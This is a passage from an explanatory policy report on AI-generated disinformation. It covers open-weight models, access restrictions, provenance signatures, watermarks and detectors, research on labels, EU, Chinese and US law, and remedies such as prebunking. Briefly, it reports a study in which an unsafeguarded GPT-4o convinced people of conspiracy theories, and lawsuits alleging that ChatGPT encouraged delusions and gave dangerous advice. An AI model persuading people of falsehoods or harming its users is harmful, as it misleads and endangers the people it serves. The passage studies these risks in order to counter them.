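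Only the data filtering and the training would remain, and he could change the effects of both. Anderljung and Hazell point out that releasing a model makes it harder to stop users from removing its safeguards, restoring abilities the developer took out or adding dangerous new ones. Restoring an ability takes suitable data and some skill, so filtering may still slow down someone seeking specialised knowledge about pathogens. It offers almost no protection against fake local news, because no sensible developer would have removed the ability to write news.

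Public weights also limit what a careful company can achieve by restricting its own service. If ChatGPT refuses to write the land-deal story, the man can turn to a downloaded model that will. The Russian network CopyCop has already used downloaded models. Banning propagandists early may even move their operations to where nobody can watch them. But many operators still use the companies' own services despite the risk of exposure, so those services evidently offer something they value, such as better writing or less technical work.

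Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping high-risk models behind a controlled service and having cloud companies check who rents powerful computers. These measures are easier to defend for a model that could help cause an epidemic than for one that merely writes well. A small model that can produce a fake newspaper may run on an ordinary laptop, so checks on cloud customers would not affect it.

### Blunter restrictions for weapons

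OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published in February 2025, divides risks into "frontier" and "non-frontier" and lists usage policies and monitoring for both. For frontier risks, including biological weapons and, at that time, persuasion, OpenAI could also redact data and restrict access to trusted users.

Two months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from this stricter regime. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that makes tools against manipulated media, told Fortune that this was a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation, partly because persuasion is difficult to test before release. That argument is weaker for a downloaded model, because nobody enforces the terms.

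For weapons, a company can restrict a whole subject without working out what each user intends. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests concern dangerous details of virology, and that ten of those are malicious. Blocking all 1,000 would stop the ten but also mean refusing 990 legitimate requests. If 50,000 requests concerned news and politics and 100 of those were malicious, blocking the subject would mean refusing 49,900 legitimate requests to prevent harm that would usually be far smaller. These numbers are invented, but news and politics are a broader subject than dangerous details of virology.

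Verified access can reduce how much a narrow restriction hinders legitimate users. According to a summary on the page for Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness*, the company's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Claude models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Wybitul recommends a similar system that would require proof of affiliation with a recognised institution for advanced work in fields such as bioengineering, but not for everyday requests. He accepts that such checks raise problems of privacy and unequal access, and that classifier errors would sometimes leave users needing credentials to get harmless answers.

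A similar scheme for political writing would be much harder to justify. It would let a company decide who was respectable enough to get help with an article about the government, and it would exclude most ordinary citizens. It would not reliably exclude propagandists either. One of the people Anthropic caught supplying Russian state media with Claude-written articles was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who could have shown plenty of journalism experience.

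## Labels, provenance, law and public resilience

A company that cannot tell which of its customers are propagandists can still mark everything its models produce, so that social networks and readers can recognise it later. It can attach a signed record to each file or hide a watermark in the content itself. If both are missing, software called a detector can estimate from the content alone whether a machine made it. None of these methods checks whether the content is true. A generated diagram can be accurate, and a genuine photograph can mislead if its caption gives the wrong date.

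### Signed records

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, explains how it works. The software that creates an image records which model made it and when. It also calculates a hash, a short code that would be different if anyone altered the picture. It then signs both with a digital signature that only the company's private key can produce. A social network can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the picture or the record.

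The signature on a provenance record is practically impossible to forge, but the record is easily lost because many social networks delete it from uploaded files to save space or protect privacy. A missing record is therefore very weak evidence that an image is fake, especially as most genuine photographs have no record either.

A valid signature also doesn't guarantee that a statement is true, because C2PA does not require anyone to verify the information before signing it. Fritz adds that the standard accepts signatures made with expired or revoked certificates. C2PA records often exceed 10 kilobytes and are sometimes larger than the picture itself, which gives websites another reason to delete them. A rival system called SEAL uses much smaller signatures and publishes the keys through the internet's domain name system, so people can check a signature without contacting a company's server.

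### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive the loss of the file's record. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, changes an image's pixels in ways that people cannot see but matching software can detect.

A text watermark relies on the choice of words, because text has no pixels to alter. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID for future Claude models. After "The weather today was cold and", a model might reasonably choose "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number decides between them. The watermark replaces this number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text fits the choices the key would have produced.

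In a simplified version, the key gives each word a score of 0 or 1. About half the words in ordinary text would score 1 by chance. Suppose that 60% do in watermarked text. If k of a text's n words score 1, its distance from the chance result, in standard deviations, is

(k − n/2) / (√n / 2)

| Words | Expected to score 1 by chance | Scoring 1 with a watermark | Standard deviations from chance | Odds of ordinary text scoring this high |
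|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 1.4 | About 1 in 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 2.8 | About 1 in 350 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 600 | 6.3 | Less than 1 in a billion |

The watermark is therefore of little use on short comments, which many influence operations produce in bulk. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters of the EU's code on marking discussed a threshold for very short texts with the main developers and set it at 200 tokens, about 150 words.

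Factual passages and computer code carry a weaker watermark, because they leave the model fewer choices. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, and that the watermark does not show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's cannot identify text from ChatGPT. A propagandist who runs a downloaded model can switch the watermarking off.

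Hanqing Guo, an engineer at the University of Hawaii, told The Innovator that no watermark is perfectly robust in practice. For example, a determined person can have another model redraw a watermarked image.

### Detectors

Detectors of AI-written text don't need help from the company that made the model. They look for patterns common in such text, such as frequent use of "quietly". But people sometimes write with the same patterns, and new models can lack the patterns found in older ones. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI.

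Those were early detectors, but the problem remains. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the EU's code leaves detecting unmarked content optional because the methods are not yet mature enough. Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms where generated content is rare. The classifiers that developers run on their own services have the same problem.

### One image from posting to reposting

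Suppose the man behind the *Wexbridge Courier*, the newspaper that does not exist, wants a picture of the councillor accepting an envelope of cash. His image generator adds a signed record and a watermark to the image.

| What happens to the picture | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| He downloads it | Intact | Intact |
| He posts it on a social network | Survives only if the network keeps it | Usually survives |
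| A reader takes a screenshot | Lost, because a screenshot is a new file | Should survive |
| Another reader crops the screenshot and reposts it | Lost | Weaker, but perhaps still detectable |
| Someone has a second model redraw it | Lost, though the second model may add its own | May be lost |

A surviving watermark helps readers only if somebody checks for it. The social network where the man posts the picture could verify the signed record and add a visible label, but that label is part of the web page, so a screenshot of the picture may not include it. Whoever hosts the screenshot would then need software that recognises the right company's watermark.

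Until recently, many generators did not add such marks. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% visibly labelled deepfakes.

### How labels affect belief

The best-known label experiments warned people that a story was false, which is different from telling them that AI made it. In one experiment for *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing on social media. They randomly assigned participants to see no labels, warnings on some false headlines, or both these warnings and labels confirming some true headlines.

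| Labels shown | False headlines shared, with a warning | False headlines shared, without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings, plus confirmation of some true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

The warnings reduced sharing of the headlines that carried them by 13.7 percentage points, but increased sharing of the other false headlines by 6.4. Participants apparently took the lack of a warning as a sign that someone had checked the story. If these two effects stayed the same, warnings would reduce the sharing of falsehoods overall only if they covered more than

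6.4 / (13.7 + 6.4) ≈ 32%

of the false stories. Confirming true stories removed the problem, probably because a missing label no longer looked like approval. Signed records from cameras could do something similar for genuine photographs, but only once they are common.

Labelling content as AI-generated reduces trust in it even when it is true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline as false. Many participants assumed the label meant that AI had written everything without human supervision, so a clearer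 description of AI's role might reduce trust in accurate reporting less.

Labels seem to weaken arguments even less. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. Some read that an AI had written it, some read that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the labels, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. This is reasonable, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it. A label is more useful on a picture of a bribe, where the main question is whether the event took place.

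### The EU's marking and disclosure duties

Article 50 of the EU AI Act targets deception about whether something came from a machine. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them under their own authority. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes do not count as deployers. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarises the duties that bear on generated content:

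- Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty began on 2 August 2026.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that machines can detect it. This also began on 2 August, but an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. This began on 2 August.

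The delay comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026. Breaking these rules can cost a large company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Deployers' duty to disclose AI's role in a text has a large exception for text that a person has substantively reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The man behind the *Courier* could edit his land-deal story, take editorial responsibility for it and publish it without a label, even if it were still just as false. The exception makes sense for honest newspapers, whose editors answer for what they print. It also confirms that Article 50 regulates the undisclosed use of AI, while lies fall under other laws, such as those on defamation.

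A voluntary code, separate from the EU's code on systemic risk, explains how companies can comply. It calls for providers to use both signed records and watermarks, because neither is sufficient alone. The marks should withstand screenshots. Anthropic counts about 190 signatories. The code only encourages social networks to preserve the marks, and Slaughter and May find it unclear who would be liable if someone stripped the marks from a deepfake and spread it.

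The same amendment banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, this ban also took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. A provider breaks it by offering a system for that purpose, or by offering one without reasonable safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The regulation does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so many of the bikini images that Grok made in January would fall outside the ban.

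Enforcement has barely begun. The EU's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but national authorities are responsible for most deployers. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points, which were due in August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

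### China's labelling rules

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and are also meant to stop generated content from confusing or deceiving the public. They require companies that generate content to add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. Unlike Article 50, they also require social networks to check uploads. If a network finds the hidden label, it must tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user declares that AI was involved, the network marks the content as possibly generated. If it finds only other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected.

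This would help with the screenshot of the councillor, since a social network could not ignore a missing record. But the "suspected" label depends on detectors, so some genuine pictures will receive it. In February 2026, China's internet regulator announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts over unlabelled AI content and removed more than 540,000 items. Those figures don't show whether fewer people were deceived.

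### American laws on sexual images and elections

The United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI content, according to the think tank CEPA, though several states have passed their own laws. The federal Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, instead targets a particular harm by making it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. It also requires social networks and similar services to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

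The criminal provisions applied immediately, and in 2026 an Ohio man became the first person convicted under them. Services had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The law works even when an image has no marks, because the victim knows she did not consent and nobody has to prove how the image was made. But she has to find the image first, and by then people have already seen it. Civil liberties groups also worry that the short deadline will lead services to delete lawful material without checking it.

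More than half of American states have laws on deepfakes in elections. They typically ban deceptive depictions of candidates shortly before a vote, or require a disclosure. These laws must comply with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects much political speech even when it is false.

In 2024 California passed one law against knowingly distributing deceptive election content and another requiring large platforms to block or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws. A federal judge struck them down in August 2025, ruling that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and that the distribution law violated the First Amendment. An appeals court refused on procedural grounds to suspend a similar Minnesota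 law, and did not decide whether it was constitutional.

A disclosure rule restricts less speech than a ban, but a large compulsory notice can still ruin a joke. Voluntary disclosure has not been an adequate substitute for a rule. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found that more than 70% of the AI-made videos it identified in the 2026 midterm campaign carried no notice.

### Consumer law and the suits against OpenAI

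State attorneys general have tried using existing consumer law, which prohibits companies from misleading customers about their products, against OpenAI. Eight of them sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports their central allegation that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with, or failed to discourage, suicide and violence.

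Under this approach, a state would only have to show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, not that a particular chatbot answer was illegal. This could work for harm to a chatbot's own users, who relied on those assurances. It is much less suited to a deepfake or a false news story, whose victims usually never bought or used the product.

The allegations remain unproven. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Even if the states win, the company might make more modest promises instead of a safer product, unless a court or settlement requires changes to ChatGPT.

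### Advance warnings, fact-checks and teaching

People can also learn to resist falsehoods that labels and laws have not stopped. "Prebunking", or psychological inoculation, warns people about manipulative techniques before they encounter them. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos about techniques such as emotional language and false choices for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). Six controlled experiments with 6,464 people found that the videos helped viewers recognise the techniques. The team then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and tested recognition with a single question to 22,632 users, some of whom had seen an advertisement within the previous day. Viewing an advertisement improved recognition by about 5% on average, a modest gain from a cheap advertisement. The question did not test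 whether viewers later believed or shared fewer falsehoods.

Fact-checking has a larger effect on the people it reaches. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Porter and Wood ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to see a false claim alone, the claim followed by a correction, or neither. The corrections reduced false beliefs by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, whereas the false claims had raised them by less than 0.07. Most of the improvement was still detectable more than two weeks later. Outside experiments, people who see a falsehood often don't see the correction.

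Teaching people to spot false news has had mixed results, which seem to depend partly on how much teaching they receive. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested Facebook's brief tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to distinguish false headlines from mainstream ones by 26.5% in the United States and by 17.5% among highly educated Indians online, but had no measurable effect in a rural sample in northern India. A longer course did better in a similar setting. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 13,500 teenagers in 583 villages in Bihar, a poor Indian state, who were assigned to either several classes on misinformation or classes in another subject. Four months later, the students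 who took the misinformation classes were still better at judging news, and their parents had improved as well.

Efforts to counter misinformation risk making people suspicious of everything. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of fact-checks and media-literacy advice on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Both reduced belief in false statements, but also in true ones. Trials that measure only belief in false statements will miss the second effect.

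### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

The persuasive ability that makes chatbots useful to propagandists can also help correct false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against that evidence. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. The counterarguments reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended the conversation no longer confident that the theory was true. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

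The result suggests that evidence can influence such believers. A model with extensive information about the subject can address each believer's particular reasons, which a general article cannot do. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, and a committed believer might never start such a conversation at home.

The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), by some of the same researchers, Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, and a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the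 new beliefs.
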